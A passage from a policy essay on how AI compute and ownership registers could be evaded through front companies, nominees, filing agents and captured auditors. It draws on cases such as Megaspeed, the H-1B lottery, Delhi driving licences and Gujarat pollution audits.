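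The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to confirm that the license requirement still applied, which it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. Tom's Hardware reports in *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) that one unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that foreign subsidiaries had probably acquired hundreds of thousands of servers. That number is little better than a guess, but a year of uncertainty about such a basic question encouraged subsidiaries to buy.

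Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026) notes that data centres already holding unlicensed chips may keep using them until BIS says otherwise. A subsidiary that bought chips during the confusion may therefore still have its computing power.

A Chinese company also has a strong reason to hide its ownership of a foreign subsidiary. The January 2026 chip rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a subsidiary in Malaysia that discloses its Chinese parent should expect a refusal.

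### Who owns Megaspeed?

The parent test requires someone to know who the parent is. Researchers who investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, could not establish who owns it. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises the ownership history traced by C4ADS, a Washington research nonprofit. Megaspeed belonged to 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 2023, when Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, bought it. During the transition, a Chinese businesswoman was temporarily the major shareholder. C4ADS believes she may have remained in charge, because a conference identified her as Megaspeed's chairwoman as late as 2025.

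A parent test is easy to apply while 7Road owns Megaspeed. After the sale, the result depends on who owns Swiftdata, which remains unclear. The sale may have been genuine, but an exporter who looked up Megaspeed's shareholder afterwards would have found a Singaporean company instead of a Chinese one.

Megaspeed operated data centres in Southeast Asia that served Chinese clients. Tom's Hardware describes $4.6 billion of chips as having reached China through the company, but that claim is less certain than it sounds, because renting out chips in Southeast Asia is different from smuggling them into China. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

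The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, which did not require a criminal conviction. The department cited a risk that chips would reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), and will presumptively deny licence applications. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. For the next 17 months, another seller who checked only the government's list would not have found Megaspeed on it.

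Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argues in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that the listing omits the provision extending US controls to certain products made abroad. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so if he is right, Megaspeed could still buy them unless another rule prevents it.

One of the six related companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. In 2024, Apex lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. If companies had to disclose only shareholdings when they registered, the register would have missed this relationship, whatever its purpose.

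### Licences for companies with empty offices

The H200 licences give some reason to doubt that a licensing authority would do better against fronts than a register does. In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales of these chips to China in return for a cut for the government, and the Commerce Department had to review the companies involved for national security risks.

The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), another New York Times investigation, examined two companies that passed. New Matrix was less than a year and a half old. When it got its approval, it gave an address at a compound outside Beijing where thousands of other firms exist on paper. It later moved to an industrial park, where a reporter found its office empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property managers had no record of the company.

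Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List, and to its founder. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

The second company, Maginfra, had a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. It is government-owned and has no direct ownership link to Inspur on paper, but its listed address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and people who have worked for Inspur filed many of its patents. Trade records show that it imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months.

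The department appears to have approved both companies to assemble chips into servers for other customers, rather than to use the chips themselves. An assembler can lawfully do its work in someone else's factory, so an empty office does not prove that either company is a front. The department may also have had information that the reporters lacked, but it has not explained why it considered these companies suitable.

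Other licensed companies had connections that a list of shareholders and their stakes would not reveal. Several executives of Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology are relatives of the founder of Range, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors. Yindun also operates partly from a Range data centre.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

An owner who wants to stay hidden needs a company, and many firms sell shell companies. International standards call for these firms to identify the real owner. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how carefully the firms check their customers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially.

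The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from supposed customers in countries with little corruption, while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them. This let the researchers measure how much each change affected the answers, instead of relying on the firms' accounts of their own procedures.

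In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. The proportion of all approaches that succeeded was lower, because many firms never answered, and some of them may have been refusing a suspicious customer.

But a customer needs only one careless firm. If each reply had an independent 48% chance of not requiring proper identification, a customer who received five replies would have a 1 − 0.52^5, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one such firm. Real replies are not fully independent, since firms in the same country follow the same law. Even so, a register that depends on the average diligence of these firms is unreliable.

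Mentioning the rules did not make the firms more likely to follow them, and offering to pay extra made them ask for identification less often. Firms in well-known tax havens complied better than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The experiment is more than a decade old, and it tested company sellers rather than chip sellers, who have much more to lose. It still casts doubt on the common shortcuts of reminding intermediaries of the law and treating a company from a rich country as safe.

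### Who checks the ownership register?

Britain tried to expose hidden owners by publishing their names. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to declare their "people with significant control", meaning anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Anyone can search the register for free.

For years, Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, largely accepted what companies filed. The campaign group Global Witness analysed the data for its 2018 report *The Companies We Keep* and found about 4,000 controlling persons whose recorded age was under two. Most were presumably typing errors, but no check in the system had stopped them.

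Publishing the register exposed careless entries much more reliably than carefully prepared false ones. A program can flag an owner listed as two years old, or one person who claims to control a thousand companies, but it cannot detect that a 45-year-old with a real address is holding shares for someone else.

Since March 2024, Companies House has had wider powers to question and reject filings. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors and controlling persons on November 18, 2025, with a one-year transition period for existing ones. These checks should remove invented people and make it harder to use someone's name without consent. But they don't establish that the person named controls the company, so a nominee (someone who holds shares in their own name for another person) can pass them with a genuine passport.

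The United States built a similar register and then abandoned most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. Companies began reporting in January 2024 to FinCEN, a Treasury office that expected about 32 million of them to file. The register was never open to the public. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States and told foreign companies they no longer had to report American owners.

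A company like Hao Global, formed in Texas, is now exempt from reporting its owner. The full register would have shown investigators that Hsu owned it, but he wasn't hiding that. The exemption does more damage when the owner is hidden. If a foreign developer forms a company in Delaware and names a nominee as the owner to everyone who asks, a state official no longer has a federal filing to check that answer against.

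### Refrigerants and the advantage of ten companies

The European Union's register for refrigerant gases had a different problem, because one owner could gain by registering several real companies. The EU limits sales of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. Under its 2014 regulation, companies needed a quota to sell them, and the EU set aside part of the total for newcomers. Each newcomer first received what it asked for, up to an equal share of the reserve, and the EU then distributed any remainder.

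Suppose the reserve is 100 tonnes and 20 companies each want as much as they can get. Each receives 5 tonnes. If one owner then registers ten more companies, each of the 30 applicants receives 3.33 tonnes, and the owner's 11 companies receive 36.7 tonnes in total. The owner obtains more than seven times the intended share, even though every application can be true, with a real company and a real address.

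In 2019 the European Commission adopted a regulation that treated companies with the same beneficial owner as a single applicant. In the example, the owner could still have all 11 companies but would again get only one share of 5 tonnes.

However, it works only if the register names the real owner. Someone who puts each company in a different relative's name still appears to be 11 people. Another regulation, adopted in 2024, charged for quotas and required newcomers to have several years of relevant business experience. These conditions make empty companies harder to use even when officials cannot find out who really owns them.

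An AI register could count companies in the same way. If 11 firms with the same owner each buy chips or train part of a model, the authority can add up their purchases or their FLOP and compare the total with the threshold. New York already combines affiliates' revenue. The refrigerant example suggests that it should also look for a common owner when adding up compute, because several small firms may otherwise look unrelated.

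### Where the 5% and 50% lines fall

New York's 5% threshold applies to owners of private developers, and its 50% threshold applies to owners of public ones. The invented developer below shows what the two thresholds would reveal.

| Shareholder | Stake in the developer | Who is behind the shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 34% | Herself |
| Investment fund | 26% | Company Z owns 60%, a pension fund 40% |
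| Six small companies with 4.5% each | 27% | Company Z owns all six |
| Employees, none above 1% | 13% | Themselves |

Company Z owns the six small companies outright and, in this example, its 60% stake in the investment fund lets it decide how the fund votes. It therefore controls 27% + 26% = 53% of the votes in the developer and can choose the board. Its economic interest is smaller, at 27% + (0.60 × 26%) = 42.6%, because it owns only 60% of the fund.

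| Test | Who appears on the list |
|---|---|
| 5%, counting direct shareholders only | Founder (34%), fund (26%) |
| 5%, multiplying stakes along the chain | Company Z (42.6%), founder (34%), pension fund (10.4%) |
| 50%, counting direct shareholders only | Nobody |
| 50%, multiplying stakes along the chain | Nobody |
| 50%, adding up the votes that each party directs | Company Z (53%) |

The 5% threshold is low enough to include Company Z, provided the developer looks behind its direct shareholders. The phrase "beneficially own" in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* suggests that the developer should do so, but the section does not define the phrase or explain how to combine indirect stakes. A developer could produce either of the first two lists and claim to have followed the law, although the first seems hard to reconcile with the word "beneficially".

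The section also allows the list to contain "persons or entities", so naming Company Z might be enough even if Z is itself a front. An official would then have to trace Z's ownership, perhaps through several more companies, to find a human owner.

If the developer counts only direct shareholders, an owner can cheaply stay below 5% by splitting its shares among several companies. Eleven companies with 4.9% each hold 53.9% of the shares, enough to control the developer without any of them appearing in the registration. Adding together the shares of companies with a common owner, as the refrigerant rule does, would defeat this arrangement if the owner were known.

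The 50% threshold has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a shareholder that controls a public company. If the developer in the example listed its shares on a stock exchange and the stakes stayed the same, Company Z would still choose the board, but it would no longer be listed as an owner unless the state counted the votes that Z directs. In a real public company, an investor with 30% can often win shareholder votes because many small shareholders do not take part. The threshold is probably higher for public companies because securities regulators may already have better information about their large investors, but New York's own filing would not contain that information.

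The wording is also unclear for a private subsidiary of a public company. The developer is privately held, so the 5% rule seems to apply, but its ultimate parent is publicly traded, so the 50% rule seems to apply too. If the parent owns the whole subsidiary, it should be listed under either rule. If another investor owns 20%, the two rules produce different lists, and the section doesn't state which rule prevails.

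New York's law usefully requires private developers to list their former owners from the past five years, so an owner can't disappear from the filings immediately by selling its shares. If Megaspeed had been a private developer under that law, its former Chinese owner should have remained on the list until 2028, despite the sale in 2023.

### Asking who is in control

New York could instead ask who can choose most of the directors, approve the budget, order a training run, or decide who receives the finished model. For the hypothetical developer, the answer would be Company Z, whatever percentage it owned. The question would also cover a person who owns no shares but gives instructions to a nominee.

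A control test is harder to apply than a percentage threshold. Anyone with the share register can check whether a stake is above 5%, but control may depend on a private contract, a family relationship or a habit of doing what one person says, and the parties can disagree in good faith about whether it exists. A developer that wants to hide its controller can also lie about who controls it, as Hsu lied about his customers.

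The Speedmatrix loan is a difficult case. A lender with a claim on a company's entire business has a lot of influence, especially if the company cannot repay. But ordinary lenders also take security, and they usually have no right to run the borrower while it pays on time. A rule that treated every large secured lender as a controller would put many banks on the register. A better rule would require the developer to disclose such a loan and let officials read its terms before they decide whether the lender is a controller.

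A test of who controls the company would not have exposed the buyers behind Hao Global either, because Hsu controlled it himself and the customers who bought his chips had no need to. For a training run, the corresponding question is who asked for the model and who will receive its parameters. BIS has moved in this direction with its rule on remote access, which covers those who train models for a restricted company as well as the companies it owns.

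The best form would probably combine the approaches. The 5% list is easy to prepare and check, so New York has little reason to drop it. DIGIT, the state's AI office, could add a chart showing every indirect stake, anyone who has control without owning shares, and the customer for the model. It could also ask for the total held by shareholders who each own less than 5%. In the example, a list of direct shareholders accounts for only 60% of the company, which would give an official an obvious reason to ask who owns the other 40%.

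But the office receives this form only from companies that register, and a front company may never do so. Suppose a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue sets up a company under a nominee's name and uses it to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company has no revenue of its own. It must register because its real owner counts as an affiliate with more than $500 million in revenue, but on paper it has no such affiliate and looks exempt. The state would have to know who owned the company before it could tell that the company had to disclose its owner.

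New York could avoid this circularity by requiring every developer above 10^26 FLOP to file a short ownership statement, whatever its revenue, and reserving the larger duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. A genuine start-up would have to fill in one more form. Low revenue would no longer exempt a front company from disclosure, so it would have to name its owner or sign a false statement.

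## Agents who file on behalf of others

A company that registers can pay a filing agent to handle the form. The agent may know which attachments the office expects or what it means by a badly worded question. The agent may also be faster, because someone who visits the office every week wastes less time there than a newcomer does. Finally, an agent may help the company avoid the test that the procedure is meant to apply.

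Agents who sell knowledge or speed are mostly harmless. They make an honest client's form more accurate and save time, though an agent who bribes an official to move one client up the queue delays the others. Agents who sell escape from the rules defeat the purpose of the procedure, and outsiders can easily miss this because the office's files look complete. Clients usually pay a single fee, so outsiders can't tell from the price which service they bought.

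### Driving licences in Delhi

An experiment in Delhi nearly separated the three. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 people who wanted a driving licence. Applicants had to get a learner's licence, then wait at least 30 days and pass a road test at a government office. The official fees came to 450 rupees.

The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. They offered the bonus group 2,000 rupees, about a third of an average month's pay, for getting the full licence within 31 days of the learner's licence. They offered the lesson group up to 15 free driving lessons. The comparison group received neither offer. Everyone who got a licence and came back for the final interview then took a surprise driving test, run by a driving school that did not know which group each person was in. Anyone who could not tell the brake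 from the accelerator, find the clutch or describe the gears failed before the car moved.

| | Comparison group | Bonus group | Lesson group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a licence | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| Licence holders who used an agent | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| Licence holders who failed the independent test | 61% | 69% | 11% |

Wanting the licence quickly improved applicants' chances of getting it much more than being able to drive did. The researchers lost track of more people in the comparison and lesson groups than in the bonus group, but calculate that this difference could not explain the bonus group's lead.

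The use of agents accounts for most of the pattern. Among licence holders in the comparison group, only 12% of those who used an agent had taken the official road test, compared with 94% of those who did not. Those who used an agent were also 38 percentage points more likely to fail the independent test.

The agents saved their clients about two hours at the office, worth about 80 rupees at the average wage in the sample, but clients paid about 600 rupees for the service. They may have paid some of the difference for the agents' knowledge of the process, since about 30% of the people who switched to an agent partway through said they had found it confusing. But learning to drive would have cost about 1,800 rupees in fees and time, so it was cheaper to pay an agent who could get them out of the test.

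The official test did little to identify good drivers. Among people who started without an agent and took the test, about two-thirds of each group got their licence without retaking it or using an agent, although the lesson group drove far better. These people had chosen to start without an agent, so they may not be typical. Still, an examiner in the car would almost certainly have noticed who could drive. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that officials failed people arbitrarily to send them to agents.

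*Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007) offers only indirect evidence that agents pass money to officials, because the researchers did not see it happen. The published version reports that all extralegal payments went through agents, but the 2006 version had counted seven people who said they had bribed an official directly.

The researchers also sent actors with different stories to 224 agents. When the actor could not drive, every agent offered to get him a licence at almost the normal price. Only half would help an actor who had no proof of address, and they asked for about twice as much. Only 8% would try to get a licence before the legal waiting period ended. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that an official's superiors can check documents and dates later, but have no record of how well somebody drove.

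The actors collected offers, but nobody tested whether the agents could keep their promises. Each of the six stories went to fewer than 40 agents on average, so the 8% represents about three people. The contrast between skill and paperwork is too large for such small numbers to matter much.

### Why officials may prefer a difficult procedure

*Intermediaries and corruption* (Hasker and Okten, 2008) presents a mathematical model of why officials take less risk when a bribe comes through an agent than when it comes directly from a stranger. A client who bribes an official directly usually needs only one favour, so the official may take the money and do nothing, and the client may testify against him. An agent returns with new clients, which gives the official a reason to keep his word and the agent a reason to keep quiet. The model assumes that officials always deliver when an agent pays and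 are never caught.

An official who delivers a favour after a direct bribe faces an expected penalty of ρF, where ρ is the chance that the government investigates the case and F is the penalty. Let c be the cost of using an agent, minus the value of any time the agent saves the client. If ρF is at least c, all bribes go through agents. If ρF is somewhat smaller than c, the clients with the most to gain use agents and some others bribe the official directly.

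Suppose, with invented figures, that escaping a test is worth between $0 and $100 to different clients, spread evenly over that range. An agent costs $30, and an official who takes a direct bribe keeps his word 80% of the time. The official sets the bribes that earn him the most. Solving the model gives the share of clients who escape the test:

| Expected penalty for the official | No agents available | Agents available |
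|---|---|---|
| $20 | 32% | 35% |
| $60 | 16% | 35% |

In the example, tripling the expected penalty halves the number of clients who escape if there are no agents, but has no effect on that number if there are. A fifth of the clients who used to bribe the official directly give up, but the rest switch to agents, whose bribes always work. These two effects cancel exactly because the clients are spread evenly. With other distributions, heavier penalties could make the problem slightly better or even worse.

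Moving officials between posts has a similar weakness. A client cannot rely on an official who has just arrived, but an agent stays and gets to know the replacement. Hasker and Okten cite a Tanzanian campaign that dismissed corrupt officials, after which private businesses hired them and used their contacts to build new networks. Requiring more signatures limits what any one official can waive but makes the procedure harder to complete without help.

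The model's assumption that nobody catches the agents is more realistic for an informal trade than for a law firm that could lose its licence. Hasker and Okten also warn against treating heavy use of agents as proof of corruption, since everybody may hire one only because the rules require an expert.

*Bureaucracy intermediaries, corruption and red tape* (Fredriksson, 2014) models how agents affect the length of a bureaucratic procedure. If the length stays the same, people who use agents are better off than they would be without agents or corruption. But corrupt officials have a stronger incentive to lengthen the procedure when agents are available, probably because a longer procedure makes the agent's shortcut more valuable and officials can demand part of the fee. In the model, this leaves people worse off than if officials could take bribes only directly.

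The model in *Red tape and corruption* shows that a corrupt official may benefit from excessive paperwork even without agents. In *Intermediaries in corruption* (2013), a laboratory experiment on petty bribery, adding a go-between made bribery morally easier for both citizens and officials, and corruption increased.

### The visa lottery

The Delhi agents made money by getting clients past a test. In the US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs, companies could improve a client's chances just by filing more forms. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the annual limits as 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees.

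US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) introduced online registration in 2020. An employer paid $10 to enter a worker's name in a draw and prepared a full application only if that name was drawn. A lawyer or other representative could file for many companies.

An employer could register a worker only once, but several employers could register the same worker, and each registration was a separate entry in the H-1B lottery. Some workers had several real job offers. A lawyer told SHRM, a human resources association, that others used extra registrations to improve their odds. The official counts come from USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) and, for the latest years, WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*.

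| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people entered more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

For fiscal 2024, USCIS selected about 25% of eligible registrations. A worker with one registration had about a 25% chance of selection, while a worker with four had roughly a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4). Each worker who bought extra entries reduced everyone else's odds, which gave honest workers a reason to do the same.

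For fiscal 2025, USCIS began to draw people instead of registrations, identifying each person by passport or travel document number. Each worker now had one chance, however many employers had registered them. If a worker was drawn, all of those employers could apply, which is why USCIS (2024) reported 120,603 selected registrations for 114,017 people. Registering a worker a second time therefore no longer improved their odds, though a worker with two real job offers could still choose between them.

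Registrations fell by 38% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, almost entirely because there were fewer duplicates. MyAttorneyUSA (2025) gives about 446,000 workers for the first year and 442,000 for the second, with about 52,000 employers in both. USCIS credits its fraud investigations as well as the new draw, and nobody can separate the two effects. The fee does not explain the fall because it was still $10. The further drop in fiscal 2026 is harder to interpret because the fee had risen to $215.

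The change worked because USCIS began counting each worker once, no matter how many $10 registrations employers filed for that worker. USCIS could therefore remove the benefit of collusion without proving which companies had colluded. It also had an easier task than the European officials who distributed refrigerant quotas, because a worker's passport is much easier to check than the real owner of a company.

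A developer trying to avoid a compute register wants fewer entries, or none, whereas a visa applicant wants more. But in both cases the register should count a unit that is hard to manipulate. Extra cloud accounts and companies are as easy to create as extra visa entries, but a developer cannot easily divide the total compute behind one finished model or remove a chip from a register of serial numbers. If an authority rationed something developers wanted, such as a fixed number of chip export licences, developers would have the same reason as visa applicants to seek extra entries, and could use front companies to apply for extra shares.

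### China's filings for algorithms and AI models

China already runs a register with many more potential filers than New York's. Its duties depend on whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, rather than on training compute. Providers of recommendation algorithms that can do either must file within ten working days of starting the service, under rules in force since March 2022 (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for the public, according to a guide from the Guangzhou city government.

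A company that offers the public a generative AI model faces a harder procedure. It submits a safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions, and accounts that let officials try the model. The provincial internet regulator reviews the documents and tests the model, and if it is satisfied, the national regulator repeats the review. A company that fails must revise its documents or its model and apply again. The Chinese term for this procedure translates as "filing", but it is closer to a licence because officials can refuse. A company that builds its service on somebody else's approved model goes through a lighter procedure without the safety assessment.

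Companies may need advisers to interpret China's filing rules. Liu Tianlong (2025), a legal scholar, finds that both the legal status of algorithm filing and the limits of what companies must disclose are unclear. The law firm Han Kun reports that in July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary permission, and advised their developers to consult professionals. This shows that developers needed help with the rules, but it is not evidence that agents in China sell ways to avoid the tests.

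Agents would also find evasion harder to sell than they did in Delhi. An examiner there could skip a test and leave his superiors nothing to check, but the national regulator can open the same account and put its own questions to the model. An agent could still coach a company to pass, and the company could then change the model.

### Who would hire an agent for a compute register?

The largest AI developers are few and have their own lawyers, so they have little need for an agent to file New York's form. The form also involves no technical test to evade and no approval that a corrupt official could sell. An outside adviser could earn more by telling a company that it falls below the threshold and does not have to file.

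Requiring approval before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would make speed far more valuable. A developer who had reserved 20,000 chips at the invented price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour, would pay $960,000 for every day they stood idle, so it would gladly pay a former official who knew how to avoid delays. Even without bribes, the regulator's staff would have a reason to keep the procedure complicated if they expected to become well-paid advisers later.

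A register of every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents would create a more ordinary market for agents. Universities and medium-sized firms would have to file, often with no staff who had done it before. If 5,000 of them each needed ten hours to complete the form and a specialist needed two, agents would save 40,000 hours. An authority that banned agents would probably also get worse forms. But if one agent filed for 500 clients and misunderstood a question, all 500 entries would contain the same mistake.

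Cloud resellers might also hire agents to prepare files on their customers for chip sellers. The Delhi results suggest that such agents could most easily distort facts that officials cannot check against other documents. Officials can check an address or a serial number this way, but they may have no record of how hard a customer's chips worked. If a customer used 7.5 million H100-hours to train one model, 40% utilisation would put the total at 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, and 35% would put it at 9.4 × 10^24, just below.

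Unlike the Delhi agents, who needed an official to skip the test, an agent filing a compute estimate may not need an official's help. If nobody checks the utilisation figure, the agent can choose one low enough to keep the client below the threshold, even when the authority's staff are honest. The authority could require agents to put their names on every form, then compare each agent's filings. One client reporting 35% utilisation would attract no attention, but if 40 clients with different chips and models all reported 35% and came in just below the threshold, an official could ask the agent to explain.

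## Auditors, certifiers and privately run registries

An authority that doubts a utilisation figure could require an auditor to vouch for it. An auditor, unlike a filing agent, has a duty to examine the logs and redo the calculation. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds that total compute was above the threshold may lose the client.

Let V be the profit that the auditor expects from keeping the client, d the amount by which an honest bad report raises the chance of losing it, r the chance that somebody re-checks the report, and L what the auditor loses if the re-check exposes a false one. Leaving conscience aside, a false report pays when

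dV > rL

Suppose, using invented figures, that a client brings an auditor $1 million a year in profit for five years, so V is $5 million. If an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. If exposure would cost $10 million, a false report is more profitable when r, the chance of a re-check, is below 20%. If nobody re-checks, r is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter a false report.

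A registry funded by fees has a similar problem. It loses a fee whenever it refuses an applicant, and if a rival registry then accepts that applicant, the refusal hasn't kept it out.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed both sides of this inequality. The factories studied had to file a yearly audit of their waste water and boiler smoke, and each hired and paid its own auditor.

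Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. With fees that low, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

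The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
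- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: re-checks | New system: auditors | New system: re-checks |
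|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about 5 points, but false reporting continued, since auditors still recorded far too many dust readings just below the limit.

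An auditor who invents a pollution reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, so that the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. A compute authority could look for the same pattern in estimates just under 10^25 FLOP. The pattern alone would prove little, because a developer may lawfully stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A careful factory manager might also aim just below a pollution limit, and in Gujarat only the re-checks ruled out that explanation.

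About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest readings shrank the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

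The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them were still over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in under 10% when a plant was less than 50% over. Accurate reports apparently changed behaviour where the owner expected a serious penalty. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day might not have the same effect on a large developer.

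The new system did not lead more plants to submit audits. Each year between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted none, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system. Honest auditors would likewise improve the entries in a compute register but would not find developers who had never registered.

### Which part of the package worked?

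The experiment shows that the package made auditors more honest, but not how much each of its four parts contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The inequality suggests why the parts may depend on one another. Random assignment brings d close to zero, since the plant can no longer dismiss its auditor, but the plant can still offer a bribe, and without re-checks the auditor risks nothing by taking it. With re-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements, even an honest auditor cannot afford to take them.

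The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. The bonus is the likely cause, but the researchers introduced it for everyone at once, so another change at that time could also have contributed. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

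The effect of the incentives can be separated from differences between auditors because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. These same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the results cannot be due to better auditors joining the new system, or to auditors becoming more honest because they had more money.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive". They followed the plants for only two years and warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

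### Buying a flag

Private registrars have a longer history in shipping. Under the law of the sea, a merchant ship sails under the flag of one state, which is responsible for its safety. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and that state but does not define one, so owners can choose among states. Several states earn money by registering foreign ships for a fee and a yearly tax. Some have companies do the work. A private firm in Virginia runs Liberia's registry, one of the largest in the world, and another runs the Marshall Islands' registry.

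The owner also hires the classification society, a private body that surveys the ship and often issues safety certificates on the flag state's behalf. The Italian society RINA had surveyed the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika*, which had its certificates when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. French courts convicted both RINA and the oil company Total, but the country's highest court did not uphold the convictions until 2012, more than twelve years after the wreck.

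A fraudulent ship registry sells certificates in the name of a state that never authorised it. Its customers include owners of tankers that carry sanctioned oil and can no longer get a reputable flag. In December 2025 US forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela, and Guyana announced that the ship had been flying its flag without being on its register. Such certificates deceive only people who don't check with the state. A publicly searchable register is therefore a cheap defence, but it does not help against a real registry that admits anyone who pays.

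Ports therefore make their own checks. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, an agreement among European and North Atlantic port authorities, inspectors board foreign ships and detain those that are unsafe. They choose ships partly by the past record of the flag, the classification society and the operating company. Inspectors generally check ships with badly performing flags more often, and every day in detention costs the owner money, so a registry has a commercial reason to be strict. Ships registered in Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose registries are privately run, have generally done well in these inspections, so private management does not by itself make a registry lax.

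Port inspections only partly replace trust in the flag state. The inspector sees the hull, the engine and the papers on the day of the visit, but not who really owns the ship. A tanker that transfers its cargo at sea and calls only at friendly ports may never undergo a strict inspection.

New York and the EU act more like ports than flag states. Their duties apply to developers who offer models there, wherever the company has its headquarters, so a developer cannot escape them by incorporating in a state with easier rules. But inspectors cannot see how many operations went into a finished model the way they can see rust on a hull.

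### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois?

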